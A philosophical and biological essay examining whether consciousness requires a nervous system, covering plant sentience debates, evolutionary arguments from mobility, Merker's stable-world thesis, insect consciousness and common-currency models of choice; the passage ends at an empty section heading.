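# Does Consciousness Need a Nervous System? The Argument from Adaptive Benefit

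## The argument and the terms it uses

Philosophers of mind and biologists both ask whether an organism can have experiences without a nervous system. The question comes up most often about plants, but it also applies to fungi, bacteria and the few animals that have no nerve cells. One common answer, the argument from adaptive benefit, is that consciousness evolved because it helps animals that move about. On this view, consciousness would waste resources in an organism that stays put, so only creatures with nervous systems, or perhaps only those with brains, have it. The argument combines claims about behaviour, the resources consciousness uses, how natural selection works and nerves, and any of these could be false while the others are true.

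The everyday version of the argument concerns pain. GenV, a vegan campaign group, tells people who ask whether plants suffer that pain lets an animal react quickly, to fight or flee. Since most plants cannot react quickly and none can flee, the group argues, feeling pain would bring them no advantage. The philosopher Peter Singer used a similar idea in *Animal Liberation* in 1975. In *Plant Liberation?*, Singer (2022) recalls giving three reasons to believe that many animals feel pain: their nervous systems resemble ours, they react as we do to things that hurt us, and a capacity for pain benefits a being that can move away from the source. He argued that none of these holds for plants. Only the third reason belongs to the argument from adaptive benefit, and the other two do not depend on it.

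The scholarly version of the argument appears near the end of *Plants neither possess nor require consciousness* (2019), by Taiz, Alkon and colleagues, who are mostly plant biologists. Plants are sessile (fixed in one place), make their own food from sunlight, and "did not evolve to chase prey or evade predators". The group sees no sign that plants "require, and thus have evolved" consciousness, which it counts among the "energy-expensive" powers of the mind. A year later, in *Debunking a myth*, Mallatt, Blatt and colleagues (2020) called it "the standard view" that consciousness can evolve only in highly mobile organisms. Neither paper relies mainly on this reasoning. Taiz and colleagues rest their case chiefly on a survey by the neuroscientist Todd Feinberg and the biologist Jon Mallatt, who looked for the brain structures and kinds of learning that they take as signs of consciousness and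 found them only in vertebrates, arthropods and cephalopods (the group that includes octopuses and squid). The evolutionary argument explains why the signs should be limited to animals like these. Mallatt and colleagues spend most of their paper rebutting twelve claims made on behalf of plants, such as that plants anticipate events or learn by association, and use Feinberg and Mallatt's findings only for the last two.

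The reasoning is much older than either paper. In *On the Soul* (reproduced by IntraText), Aristotle argues that animals must have sensation, "since Nature does nothing in vain", and that a body capable of forward movement would perish without it. The philosopher Edward Feser, quoted in Callahan's (2012) blog post *Ed Feser*, takes plants' lack of locomotion and appetite as evidence that they have no awareness, because "awareness would be pointless in that case". Callahan replies that plants do move towards and away from things, though slowly, and that the rhododendrons in his yard curl up their leaves in extreme heat, which reduces water loss.

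### How plants became the test case

The idea that plants feel has had defenders since at least 1848, when the German philosopher Gustav Fechner published a book on it. The current dispute is more recent. In 2005 a group of researchers founded a Society for Plant Neurobiology, and Brenner, Stahlberg and colleagues (2006) launched the field in print with *Plant neurobiology*, a review in *Trends in Plant Science*. They wanted to know how plants process information from their surroundings, and they pointed to long-distance electrical signals, the movement of the growth hormone auxin from cell to cell, and plant chemicals that also occur in animal nerve cells. Their stated aims did not include the study of consciousness.

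Alpi, Amrhein and 34 other plant scientists (2007) objected to the name in a letter also headed *Plant neurobiology*. They granted that plant cells fire action potentials (brief electrical impulses) and contain substances like those that nerve cells release. But they found no evidence of neurons, synapses or a brain in plants, and complained of "superficial analogies and questionable extrapolations". The Society of Plant Signaling and Behavior says it took its present name in May 2009, after a vote to broaden its view.

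The dispute then turned from terminology to whether plants have minds. The ecologist Monica Gagliano reported that pea seedlings could learn to associate moving air with light, and argued that this kind of learning requires feelings, which then motivate the plant's choices. In response, Taiz and colleagues doubted the experiment and denied that consciousness would follow even if it held up. They added that a plant would have no use for consciousness anyway. Hamilton and McBrayer (2020), in *Do Plants Feel Pain?*, took a different approach and reached a more guarded conclusion. They looked for evidence of plant minds in testimony, behaviour, anatomy and ancestry, and found none.

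On the other side, Segundo-Ortin and Calvo (2021), in *Consciousness and Cognition in Plants*, describe a research programme with the premise that sentience could help plants to behave in the sophisticated ways they do. If that is right, the central claim of the evolutionary argument is wrong, because consciousness would be useful to organisms that stay in one place. Rosciglione (2026), in *Plant Behaviour, Adaptive Plasticity and Evolution*, allows plants a minimal, non-conscious kind of cognition. Immobility is usually taken as a reason why plants need little in the way of a mind, but Rosciglione treats it as a reason to expect complicated behaviour from them, because plants cannot escape a hostile environment and so have to be unusually flexible in how they grow and what they produce.

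### Consciousness, sentience and valence

An organism is phenomenally conscious if it has any experience at all, however faint. In the philosopher Thomas Nagel's phrase, there is something it is like to be that organism. One example of such experience is how coffee smells to the person smelling it. An animal could be phenomenally conscious without self-awareness, reflection or memory of particular past events. Biologists who ask whether a fish or a fern is conscious usually mean this basic kind of consciousness, which is also the kind that the argument from adaptive benefit concerns.

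Access consciousness means that information is available to an organism's reasoning, report and control of action, whether or not the organism feels anything. For example, a driver who reads a speed limit sign can use that information to slow down, mention it to a passenger and remember it a mile later. In ordinary human life, access and feeling nearly always occur together. Fitch, Allen and Roskies, in *Introduction*, the opening article of a journal issue on why consciousness evolved, call the distinction conceptual. They say the two may be aspects of a single biological phenomenon, and whether either can extend further than the other is an open question. The distinction matters here because it is fairly easy to explain why access to information would help an animal, but much harder to explain why feeling would.

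Sentience, in the sense that fits this debate, is the capacity for phenomenal consciousness. A dog in dreamless sleep may be feeling nothing, but it is still sentient because it can feel. Some authors reserve the word for the capacity to feel good or bad, while the review *Near and Dear?* records definitions loose enough to cover any living thing that responds to its environment. Under the loosest definition, plants are sentient whether or not they feel anything.

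Valence is the goodness or badness of a state, as in pleasure and pain. It can differ even when the stimulus is the same. Water at one warm temperature feels pleasant to cold hands and unpleasant to hands that are already too hot.

Pain has valence, but nociception, the nervous system's detection of injury, need not. The popular version of the argument is weakest on this point. People who touch a hot pan pull back before it hurts. Mallatt and colleagues describe an experiment on rats whose spinal cords had been cut off from the brain. Whenever a rat's leg drifted down, an electrode on it dipped into salt solution, completing a circuit that shocked the leg and made it lift. With repeated shocks, the leg took longer to drift down. Most researchers hold that a spinal cord on its own is not conscious. If so, an animal can withdraw from harm, and even learn in a limited way to avoid it, without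 pain. Someone who says that pain evolved to help animals flee therefore has to explain what feeling pain adds. It might help them remember the place and stay away from it, for example, but the popular version includes no such explanation.

### What a trait does and why it spread

Biologists use "function" in two senses. A trait's proximate function is what it does now in a living individual; the heart, for example, pumps blood. Its ultimate function is the effect that explains why the trait spread through a population. The two often match, but Fitch and colleagues use feathers to show that they can differ. Feathers evolved in dinosaurs that could not fly, so flight cannot be why feathers first spread. Ostriches inherited their wing feathers from flying ancestors but now use them for display or for managing heat.

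An adaptation is a trait that spread because it had an effect that improved survival or reproduction. For example, the asymmetric shape of a bird's flight feathers is an adaptation that helps generate lift. An exaptation is a trait that arose for one reason, or for none, and later became useful in a way that improved fitness. Feathers themselves are an exaptation for flight, since they existed before any bird flew.

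A by-product, which philosophers also call a spandrel, is a trait that exists because it comes with another trait that selection favoured. The blind spot of the human eye is an example. In vertebrates the nerve fibres run across the inner surface of the retina and leave the eye together through one small patch, which has no room for light-sensitive cells. The resulting gap in the visual field gave no reproductive advantage, but it came with an eye that was very useful as a whole. Aristotle's principle already allowed for such cases, since he accepted that some natural things are only "concomitants of means to an end".

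Traits can also spread by chance, which biologists call genetic drift. Suppose two shades of down keep chicks equally warm and well hidden. A storm carries six birds to an empty island, five of them with the darker shade. Their descendants will probably be dark, even though dark down has no advantage. Drift matters most in small populations and for traits that have little effect on survival or reproduction.

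Consciousness could in principle be an adaptation, a by-product of something else that brains or bodies do, an accident of descent, or a feature that arose for no reason and proved useful later. The argument from adaptive benefit works only if consciousness is an adaptation, or at least something that selection would have removed wherever it brought no net benefit.

### Neurons, nerve nets and brains

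A neuron is a cell that specialises in signalling. It sends electrical impulses along its length and passes the signal to other cells at junctions called synapses, usually by releasing a chemical. A brain is a dense concentration of neurons, normally in the head, that takes in information from the senses and coordinates the body as a whole. An animal can have a nervous system without a brain. In sea anemones and the small freshwater polyp *Hydra*, for example, neurons spread through the body in a loose mesh with no centre, called a nerve net.

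Bacteria and other single-celled organisms, fungi, algae and plants have no neurons. Two groups of animals, sponges and placozoans, also lack them, although Taiz and colleagues name the sponge as the only multicellular animal without neurons. Placozoans are flat sea creatures, a few millimetres across or smaller, that move without neurons by gliding over surfaces on beating hairs. Plants do send electrical signals, and Mallatt and colleagues give the speed of their action potentials as 0.04 to 0.6 metres per second, compared with 0.5 to 100 in animals.

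### The argument in six steps

With these terms in hand, the argument from adaptive benefit runs as follows.

1. Consciousness changes what an organism does.
2. These changes raise survival or reproduction by guiding the movement of the whole body.
3. Consciousness is costly.
4. Natural selection does not build, or keep, costly traits that bring no benefit.
5. So sessile organisms lack consciousness.
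6. Flexible movement of the whole body needs nerves or a brain, so consciousness needs them too.

Step 1 is false if consciousness has no physical effects at all, as epiphenomenalism holds. Selection works on differences in what organisms do, so it could not have favoured a feeling that made no difference. Fitch and colleagues use this point against the philosopher's "zombie", an imaginary creature that behaves exactly as a conscious being does but feels nothing. If the painfulness of pain is what makes an animal avoid a place afterwards, they argue, then a creature without the feeling would also lack the avoidance, and so would behave differently from a conscious one. A defender of zombies can reply that such creatures might be conceivable under different laws of nature, even if feeling affects behaviour under ours. Still, anyone who gives consciousness an evolutionary purpose has to accept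 step 1. The step could also fail in a less drastic way, if feeling accompanies the brain processing that guides behaviour but contributes nothing to the result.

Step 2 requires that guiding the body from place to place be the only benefit of consciousness, or the only one large enough to matter. Otherwise the conclusion does not extend to plants. Nearly everyone who gives consciousness a function agrees that it could help an animal guide its movement. But step 2 is false if consciousness would also help an organism in other ways, for example by dividing resources between growth and defence or regulating its internal chemistry. Damasio and Damasio (2024), in *Sensing, feeling and consciousness*, tie consciousness to homeostasis, the regulation that keeps an organism's internal state within the limits of life, and plants need homeostasis too. They nevertheless hold that plants get by with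 "covert" sensing and responding, and they connect this with the lack of a nervous system, so one can deny that plants are conscious without accepting step 2.

Callahan's curling leaves raise another problem for the same step. If movement is what counts, a defender of the argument has to explain why the movement of a leaf or the growth of a root does not qualify. The words "whole body" exclude these cases, but that restriction needs a defence. One might be that an animal changes everything it senses at once when it changes its position, while a bending stem does not.

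Step 3 would be false if there were an organism that already did all the processing it needed and for which feeling required no additional resources. Taiz and colleagues use a single adjective to assert that consciousness is expensive. In *Plants don't think, they grow*, a UC Santa Cruz news release about the paper, Taiz instead says that the brain is a very expensive organ. This supports the claim about consciousness only if consciousness requires a brain, which is the question in dispute.

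Step 4 is a sound rule of thumb, but it has exceptions. Population geneticists use a rough threshold for when it applies. Let *s* be the proportion by which a trait lowers an organism's expected number of offspring, and *N* the effective size of the breeding population. When *s* is much smaller than 1/(2*N*), chance outweighs selection, and the trait can persist or even spread. With 10,000 breeding individuals, the threshold is 0.00005, or one lost offspring in 20,000. A real disadvantage would usually exceed that, so the step is reasonable for clearly harmful traits but useless for traits that do almost no harm. It also fails when selection cannot remove a harmful trait on its own, as with the blind spot, which is tied to something far more beneficial.

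The "keep" half of step 4 has good support. Some proponents of conscious cells argue that consciousness began in bacteria and would have stayed in all their descendants, because evolution rarely discards a useful trait. Mallatt and colleagues answer that traits are commonly lost. This also helps the argument from adaptive benefit, because a lineage that settled in one place could then have lost whatever feeling its ancestors had.

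Step 5 is the conclusion drawn from the first four, and a single sessile organism with feelings would refute it. It applies to some animals as well as plants. Corals stay in place, and so do adult barnacles, which swim as larvae before cementing themselves to a rock. Aristotle had already remarked that many animals have sensibility "but remain fast and immovable throughout their lives". A careful version of the step would cover only organisms that never move about at any stage of life. It would treat barnacles as an awkward middle case, since they might keep a capacity that was useful when they were young or lose it once they settle.

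Step 6 would fail if something without nerves moved flexibly enough. Placozoans and many single cells travel without neurons, so the step depends heavily on what "flexible" means. Mallatt and colleagues report work on social amoebas and human cancer cells that found their way around corners and through mazes. The cells did this by a simple mechanism, breaking down the attractant chemical ahead of them and following the resulting gradient. Defenders of step 6 will say that this is not the kind of movement they mean, but they then need to explain what they do mean without simply defining it as whatever animals with brains can manage.

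If they have one, the logic of step 6 is fine. If every conscious organism moves flexibly, and every organism that moves flexibly has nerves, then every conscious organism has nerves. But this shows only that consciousness and nerves occur together. It leaves open whether nerves produce consciousness or are simply what organisms that move flexibly happen to have on this planet.

### Three conclusions that people run together

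People draw at least three different conclusions from these steps. The most modest is that consciousness is improbable in an organism without locomotion. Steps 1 to 5 support this conclusion even if there is some doubt about each of them, though the doubt weakens the presumption. It isn't directly about nerves, since it applies to a sessile animal with a nerve net but not to a gliding placozoan, which has no nerves.

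Another conclusion is the historical claim that, on Earth, consciousness did not evolve in anything without a nervous system. This conclusion requires step 6 as well as the other steps, and the steps must hold for every lineage, including fungi and bacteria. The argument denies consciousness to plants because they don't move around, but many bacteria swim. Whether it also excludes those bacteria depends on how much flexibility step 6 requires.

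The strongest conclusion is that consciousness cannot exist without a nervous system. No account of what natural selection did can establish this. Every bird that flies has feathers, and biologists can explain how feathers suit flight, yet bats and insects fly without them. Supporting the strongest conclusion requires a theory of what consciousness is and why only neurons could produce it. Mallatt and colleagues have such a theory, that consciousness emerges from complex networks of neurons, and they defend it on grounds of anatomy and learning. The argument from adaptive benefit is consistent with that theory but does not establish it. Singer's article shows how far apart the conclusions can be. In it, he recalls his claim that belief in plant pain is unjustified, under a subheading that calls it foolish to exclude some unknown physical basis for consciousness in plants.

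Much of the confusion comes from moving directly from "plants do not need consciousness" to "plants do not have it". Science News makes this move: its headline reports a biologist's argument that plants "aren't conscious", and the caption adds that they have no need for the awareness that animals have. Suppose consciousness would bring a plant no benefit. If it does not reduce the plant's fitness either, selection neither removes it nor favours it, and we cannot infer from the plant's needs whether it is there. If it does reduce fitness, but selection cannot separate it from a trait that the plant needs, it stays. Its uselessness counts against its presence only if it reduces fitness (step 3) and selection can remove useless traits that do so (step 4). In their sentence, Taiz and colleagues use the word "energy-expensive" in place of step 3 and the word "thus" in place of step 4.

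A defender might appeal to complexity instead of cost and say that nothing so intricate would arise unless selection built it. This is reasonable, and it amounts to the "build" half of step 4. But it assumes that consciousness is a separate and intricate piece of machinery. Someone who thinks that feeling comes with life, or with any sufficiently rich information processing, will not accept that assumption.

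Plants may also not "need" consciousness in the sense that biologists can explain plant behaviour without it, whatever the plants themselves need. The plant biologist Bennett, in a commentary on an article by Segundo-Ortin and Calvo, writes that plant sentience is not required "to understand or interpret the behaviour of plants". If Bennett is right, researchers have no reason from behaviour to credit plants with feeling, and the burden of proof stays with those who do. This point does not depend on a premise about natural selection or any disadvantage of being conscious. It is also weaker, since it justifies declining to say that plants are conscious but does not by itself justify saying that they are not.

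## Why moving animals might need consciousness to perceive a stable world

The defence of step 2 that depends most directly on movement concerns perception. An animal that moves changes what its own senses pick up, and it has to separate those changes from events in the world. In *The liabilities of mobility* (2005), the neuroscientist Bjorn Merker traced consciousness to the problems this causes mobile animals when they decide what to do. If Merker is right, an organism that stays put would lack the main reason for being conscious, and the restriction to whole-body movement would no longer look arbitrary.

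### How movement scrambles the senses

The biologists Erich von Holst and Horst Mittelstaedt used the term reafference for sensory change that an animal causes by its own movement, and exafference for change that comes from outside. Signals from the retina alone are not enough to tell the two apart. Suppose a person's eye turns right at 10 degrees a second while a tree stands still in front of it. The tree's image drifts left at 10 degrees a second, just as it would if the eye were still and the tree were moving left at that speed.

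The brain can solve this with an efference copy, an internal copy of the command it sends to the eye muscles. With rightward motion as positive, the rule is:

motion in the world = motion of the image + motion of the eye

For the tree, −10 + 10 = 0, so it is standing still. If a bird's image drifts at −5 during the same eye movement, the sum is −5 + 10 = +5, so the bird is flying right at 5 degrees a second. Without the copy, the person would see both the tree and the bird moving left.

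Anyone can make this system fail by pressing on an eye. In *Why subjective consciousness?* (2005), an essay on Merker's article, Stan Franklin asks readers to close the left eye, look at something about a foot away and press gently on the upper right side of the right eyelid. The object seems to move. The usual explanation is that the finger turns the eye but the brain has sent the eye muscles no command, so it has no copy to add. If the finger turns the eye right at 10 degrees a second, the image motion is −10 and the missing copy adds 0, so a motionless object appears to slide left.

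Correcting for movement is harder when the head and trunk turn as well as the eye. Suppose the eye turns right in the head at 10 degrees per second, the head turns right on the trunk at 20, and the trunk turns left at 5. The line of sight then moves right at 25 degrees per second, so a stationary tree drifts left at 25 relative to it. To perceive the tree as still, the brain has to include all three movements in its correction. If it leaves out the trunk, it corrects by 30 instead of 25, and the tree seems to move right at 5 degrees per second.

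Walking is harder still to correct for, because it shifts near objects across the image faster than distant ones. When an animal walks at a metre a second, a tree two metres to its side moves across its view at about 29 degrees a second, and one 20 metres to its side at about 3. No single correction cancels both motions, so the animal needs some estimate of distance as well as a record of its own movement.

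The senses also have to agree on where things are. Suppose a cricket chirps 20 degrees to the right of where a person's nose points. If the eyes point 15 degrees right, the cricket's image lies 5 degrees right of the centre of gaze. If the eyes then turn to 10 degrees left, the image lies 30 degrees right of centre, while the ears still place the chirp at 20. Merker (2007), in *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex*, treats the arrival of mobile eyes as a turning point in vertebrate evolution. Once eyes could turn independently of the head, a place on the retina no longer matched a fixed direction from the head or body, and the brain needed some way to realign sight, hearing and touch.

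### Merker's inference

People move their eyes two or three times a second, yet the room appears to stay still. They are aware of a world of objects that includes their own body, but they notice almost none of the corrections that keep that world stable, or of the thousands of muscle movements they use to act in it.

Merker infers the purpose of consciousness from this contrast. If consciousness contains the finished scene but not the processing that produces it, it probably serves a task that needs only the finished scene. Merker thinks that task is deciding what to do next. In the 2005 article, Merker writes that consciousness provides "a stable arena for our actions" and concludes that it arose to handle the logistics of decision-making in mobile animals with centralised brains.

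Merker's 2007 article explains that an animal has to choose a target, an action and which of its needs to serve first, and that the best choice on each depends on the other two. A thirsty antelope should usually head for the nearer of two pools, but not if it would have to turn round at full gallop to get there, or if a lion is lying beside that pool. Merker argues that the brain saves effort by representing all three in one format. This is a model of the body inside a model of the world that stays still when the animal moves, with feelings that reflect current needs pushing the choice one way or another. Body and world share one set of coordinates, whose origin in humans seems to lie behind the bridge of the nose. Merker's central claim is that a brain organised in this way is conscious, because it has a point of view on a world from inside a body.

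The brain also has to control behaviour through relatively few neurons. Merker (2013), in *The efference cascade, consciousness, and its self*, compares the roughly 20 billion neurons of the human cortex with the about a hundred thousand motor neurons that carry out everything the cortex can make the body do. An animal can't walk in two directions at once, so at some point the brain must reduce a huge amount of parallel processing to one course of action. A single, settled estimate of the situation would be useful at that point.

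Breathing is Merker's best example. It runs without awareness as long as the gases in the blood stay within normal limits. When they go badly wrong, the person feels a panic of suffocation and may need to act with the whole body, by clearing the airway or climbing out of a pit full of carbon dioxide. So breathing enters consciousness just when it starts to matter for choosing targets and actions. The match isn't perfect, because the feeling of suffocation depends mainly on carbon dioxide, and people who breathe pure nitrogen can pass out with little sense of it. But natural selection would hardly have prepared anyone for pure nitrogen, so this exception counts little against Merker's argument.

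Merker does not think that movement alone is enough for consciousness. Box jellyfish hunt and can steer towards or away from what they sense, using four semi-independent pacemakers and a nerve net, but Merker sees no reason to credit them with experience. He bases this on how their nervous systems are organised rather than on their simplicity. He places the origin of consciousness at the start of the vertebrate line, when mobile, image-forming eyes evolved and the brain regions that control them became linked to those that control motivation. These regions lie in the upper brainstem, well below the cortex.

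Rats that have had their cortex surgically removed give some support to this location. They still stand, climb, groom, swim and mate, and females operated on as newborns can raise pups. This shows that the lower parts of a rat's brain can organise purposeful behaviour in space, but not that such a rat feels anything. A sceptic could cite the same animals as evidence that purposeful behaviour does not need feeling.

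### Insects and the view from here

In 2007 Merker doubted that insects had the right kind of brain. A headless ant can survive for a while and, with enough stimulation, still perform many complex actions, which suggests that the brain is not in overall command. The philosopher Colin Klein and the biologist Andrew Barron disagreed, arguing in *Insects have the capacity for subjective experience* (2016) that the insect brain has a central system that does much the same job as the vertebrate midbrain. Merker welcomed the proposal in *Insects join the consciousness fray* (2016), saying that it made parts of the insect brain plausible candidates for a first-person viewpoint.

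Klein and Barron's addition matters for step 2 because it ties consciousness to a problem that moving animals face rather than to the anatomy of one group. In *Insect consciousness*, their 2016 reply to commentators, they trace the key features of consciousness to the time when organisms began moving around under their own control. If two lineages with very different brains arrived at the same kind of solution, the demands of movement explain this better than an accident of vertebrate history does.

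*Phenomenal interface theory* (Klein and Barron, 2025) uses a foraging bee as an example. She needs nectar and pollen, has to avoid predators and obstacles, gets no reward until she returns to the hive, and changes her later options with every flight. Her brain has to combine what she senses, the state of her body and what she has learned about the value of things, and estimate the value of each possible action on several separate dimensions. Klein and Barron call the system that does this a phenomenal interface. The choice among the actions happens afterwards, in processing that their theory does not specify.

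Correcting for self-motion is central to the proposal. Flies use an efference copy, a copy of the motor command, to cancel the visual effect of their own turns. The central complex, a brain region, lets an insect keep its heading when it briefly loses sight of the landmark it was steering by. Insects are also light enough for a gust to carry them off. An efference copy cannot account for that movement because no motor command caused it, yet some ants can reorient themselves after being blown off course.

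Klein and Barron argue that an animal making such corrections consistently has in effect defined a space with itself at the origin. It represents things as they are "from here", which doesn't require a concept of itself. The common framework can take whatever form works for the species, so it need not be the picture-like model of a body in a world that Merker sometimes describes. This makes their version easier to apply to a bee, but it weakens Merker's argument from introspection. The contrast Merker noticed concerns a vivid, stable scene, and nobody knows whether a bee has one.

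Klein and Barron place the lower limit of consciousness somewhere above *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm with about 300 neurons. The worm integrates some information, since it values food less when full, but its drives seem to work in parallel and inhibit one another without being combined in a common framework. An animal that follows a chemical gradient may also need little correction for its own movement, whereas image-forming eyes are useless without such correction. On this account, consciousness is limited to moving animals with spatial senses and flexible goals, including insects and vertebrates.

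The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith argues that subjectivity and agency developed together as animals evolved. He uses "subjectivity" for having a point of view from which things seem a certain way, and "agency" for being a source of action. Sensing benefits an animal only through what it does, and what it does changes what it senses next. On his view, reafference is useful as well as troublesome. An animal that keeps track of the changes it has caused has begun to separate itself from everything else, and it can move in order to find things out. For example, a praying mantis sways from side to side before it jumps, which makes near twigs shift more in its view than far ones, and it uses the difference to judge distance.

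Godfrey-Smith adds an account of what the subject of experience might be, whereas Merker mostly derives the subject from the geometry of gaze. Godfrey-Smith doesn't date the origin of experience, which he thinks arose gradually, and he also gives weight to the large-scale patterns of activity that nervous systems produce. The difficulty is that "subjectivity" can refer to two things. An animal can have a point of view in the sense that it distinguishes its own movements from other events, which biologists can test. That leaves open the original question of whether there is something it is like to have that point of view, and using one word for both makes it easy to miss the difference.

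### Why the result should be felt

Merker's own evidence raises a problem for all these accounts. If the corrections happen without consciousness, it is not obvious why their result should be conscious. Some of this machinery works even outside a living animal. A brainstem and spinal cord removed from a tadpole still produce signals to the eye muscles that would compensate for swimming, with no balance organs to detect movement.

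Merker calls the question of why a percept must be experienced to be useful "the central crux of consciousness theory". In the 2016 commentary, Merker answers that mobile animals save energy by choosing target, action and need together at one central point, and that the best arrangement for this places a viewpoint inside a model of the body, which is itself inside a model of the world. This arrangement gives "the first-person perspective of confronting a world from inside a body", which Merker describes as the typical condition of sentience.

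Both halves of this answer are plausible, but together they don't explain why the result should be felt. The savings explain why a brain would integrate its information, and the nested arrangement explains why experience, if there is any, has a centre and a perspective. But the savings don't require feeling, and the nested arrangement, though typical of conscious states, may not be enough to produce one.

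Access consciousness could also explain why people are aware of a steady scene but not of the corrections that produce it. A person planning a route has no use for the speed at which a tree's image slid across the retina, so we would expect access consciousness to contain finished results. A brain with access but no feeling would still separate the steady scene from the hidden corrections. Merker's observation is therefore good evidence about which information reaches the decision-making system, but much weaker evidence about what feeling contributes there.

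There is also evidence that people can use a stimulus without experiencing it. *No proof for subjective experience in insects* (Cruse and Schilling, 2016) describes an experiment in which volunteers learned to press a button when a single square appeared on a screen, but not when two squares appeared on either side of its position. The experimenters then flashed the single square for about 30 milliseconds and showed the two squares for longer immediately afterwards. The volunteers said they had seen only the pair, yet they pressed the button. Cruse and Schilling conclude that one cannot infer experience from function, even in humans. Merker could reply that a practised button press needs no arena, since the volunteers had already decided what to do. This is fair, but it limits consciousness to open choices, and animals often correct for their own movement without making an open choice.

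Absence epilepsy, which Merker uses as evidence for the brainstem, is a more awkward case. During these seizures, which often last only a few seconds, patients stare blankly and do not respond, but they usually stay upright, and some keep moving or even talking automatically. Someone who keeps walking is presumably still correcting for head and eye movements, so at least part of the stabilising seems to continue while consciousness lapses. This evidence isn't decisive, because patients remember nothing of the episode, and a forgotten experience is hard to distinguish from one that never happened. Merker suggests looking for an insect equivalent, a state in which a waking insect keeps its automatic routines but loses its more flexible behaviour. Finding one would show that the flexible behaviour depends on a separate mechanism, but not that this mechanism produces experience.

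Klein and Barron are open about this limit. They assume that activity in certain brain structures is sufficient for consciousness, then try to describe what those structures do. They compare this approach to that of the geneticist Thomas Hunt Morgan, who worked out how genes are linked on chromosomes without knowing how chromosomes carry heredity. To commentators who asked whether bees might be "natural zombies", which do all this without awareness, they replied that science will eventually close the apparent gap between function and feeling. This may be a good way to do research, but an assumption that certain processing is conscious can't also serve as evidence for it, and step 2 needs that evidence. *Functional theories can describe many features of conscious phenomenology* (2022), a commentary on later work by Merker and colleagues, makes the general complaint that such theories cannot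 account for the existence of conscious experience.

### Worms and robots

Simple animals and machines can also discount the effects of their own movement. Franklin repeats Merker's example of the earthworm, which recoils when something touches it but not from the ground it crawls over. According to Merker, large nerve fibres in the worm's nerve cord handle this locally. So this ability is not by itself a sign of consciousness, and Merker doesn't say that it is. Merker claims that local mechanisms stop working once an animal has to combine signals from several mobile senses.

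Franklin discussed machines both in the essay and in a published commentary on Merker, *Evolutionary pressures and a stable world for animals and robots*. The essay compares IDA, Franklin's software agent, with walking robots such as Sony's toy dog Aibo. IDA constantly has to choose what to do, but it has no sense organ that it moves through space. Franklin concludes that IDA is not conscious, because it doesn't face Merker's problem. A walking robot does face it, and Franklin suggests that the robot might be conscious if engineers gave it a way to build a unified, stable world of its own.

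The argument about IDA does not work. Merker's problem is supposed to explain why consciousness evolved, but a trait can exist without the pressure that first produced it. Surgical patients who receive a paralysing drug but too little anaesthetic sometimes report afterwards that they were awake, although they couldn't move. Movement may have led to the evolution of consciousness, but having an experience does not depend on moving at the time. A machine's lack of moving sensors is therefore weak evidence about whether it is conscious, unless only systems that face the problem of self-motion can become conscious.

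The Aibo case is the more useful test, because engineers have since met much of Franklin's condition. Cruse and Schilling point to reaCog, a network that controls a six-legged robot. It selects actions, navigates, learns and plans ahead, and it uses an internal model of the robot's whole body. They argue that by Klein and Barron's standards it ought to have subjective experience. They themselves think it shows signs of access consciousness but gives no reason to infer phenomenal consciousness, since nobody knows which processes produce experience. They also doubt that insects have an integrated model, because decentralised circuits can explain how ants and bees navigate. In a related 2016 commentary, the biophysicist Hans van Hateren interpreted the similarities between insect brains and the vertebrate midbrain as signs only of an advanced form of agency.

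Klein and Barron's 2025 answer is that a system must solve the problem in the right way to be conscious. They think room-cleaning robots probably don't, even though one can describe them as moving, locating themselves and mapping their surroundings. They leave open whether some artificial system might. But if a robot can face the problem and solve it without feeling, then facing it doesn't explain why bees feel, supposing they do. The explanation would have to come from the particular way bee brains work, which Klein and Barron represent with the symbol π and say is still unknown.

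The argument depends on two claims, and the first is much better supported than the second. The first is that a single, stable model of the surroundings is useful to animals with many moving senses and competing goals. The calculations needed to account for eye and neck movements support this, as does the fact that vertebrates and insects both have central systems for the job. The second is that such a model has to be conscious. Merker, Klein and Barron all rely on this claim, and their best support for it is that the model and human experience have a similar structure, with a centre, a perspective and things that matter to whoever occupies it. That is some evidence, but it falls well short of showing that the model couldn't work without being conscious.

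Even someone who accepts both claims gets a slightly different version of step 2, because the problem comes from moving sensors, and an organism can move its sensors without going anywhere. The biologist Roberto Banchi notes in a doctoral thesis that breathing and making sounds, like locomotion, cause reafference, and that only a completely stationary animal would escape it. An adult barnacle, though fixed in place, disturbs what it feels by sweeping its feathery legs through the water. A fixed animal with two turning eyes would face most of the difficulties that Merker describes, whereas a drifting jellyfish with simple senses faces few of them. So the argument from perception applies best to animals with complicated, mobile senses, and that group is not the same as the animals that travel.

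## Why choosing and learning might need feeling

An animal that perceives a stable world still has to decide what to do in it and learn from the results. The other main case for step 2 is that feeling makes choosing and learning possible, or at least much better, and that animals that move about benefit most. This argument gives pain a function beyond the withdrawal reflex, which the popular version did not.

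### Feeling as a common currency

In the 1980s and 1990s the physiologist Michel Cabanac argued that animals compare unlike needs, such as food and safety, on a single scale, and that this scale is pleasure. Researchers call such a scale a common currency. Take a hermit crab, which lives in an empty snail shell and carries it about. Suppose that the crab values its shell at 8, that an electric shock inside the shell feels like −5, and that being outside in safe water is worth 0. Then:

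value of staying = value of the shell + value of the shock

The crab stays, because 8 − 5 = 3, which is more than 0. In a poor shell worth only 3, it leaves, because 3 − 5 = −2. But if a predator is near and being outside is worth −4, the crab stays in the poor shell despite the shock, because −2 is better than −4.

The scale has to show how much better one option is than another, as well as which is better. A crab that knew only that it preferred good shells to poor ones, and no shock to a shock, could not work out whether to accept a shock to get a good shell. That is why *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* defines a common currency as a single continuous dimension that represents how good or bad each option is overall. An animal can also choose without a common currency, by following a fixed rule for each situation or by repeating what it has usually done.

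Cabanac's evidence came mostly from rat experiments, which Brown and Birch (2025) review in *When and why are motivational trade-offs evidence of sentience?* When rats had to cross a cold tunnel to reach food, they made fewer trips and ate larger meals. In a later experiment, thirsty rats crossed a tunnel to a drink sweetened with saccharin. They drank gradually more as the tunnel got warmer or the drink got sweeter, and the experimenters could predict how much a rat would drink at untested combinations. Older studies of how electric shocks affect eating had instead found an abrupt cut-off.

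The smooth pattern is good evidence that the rats were weighing the cold against the sweetness. Cabanac also concluded that the cold felt bad, the sweetness felt good, and the rats drank for as long as the experience felt good on balance. This second conclusion is weaker. One criticism, in *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems*, is that a common currency can explain such choices without every choice involving conscious pleasure.

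### Trade-offs in crabs, bees and worms

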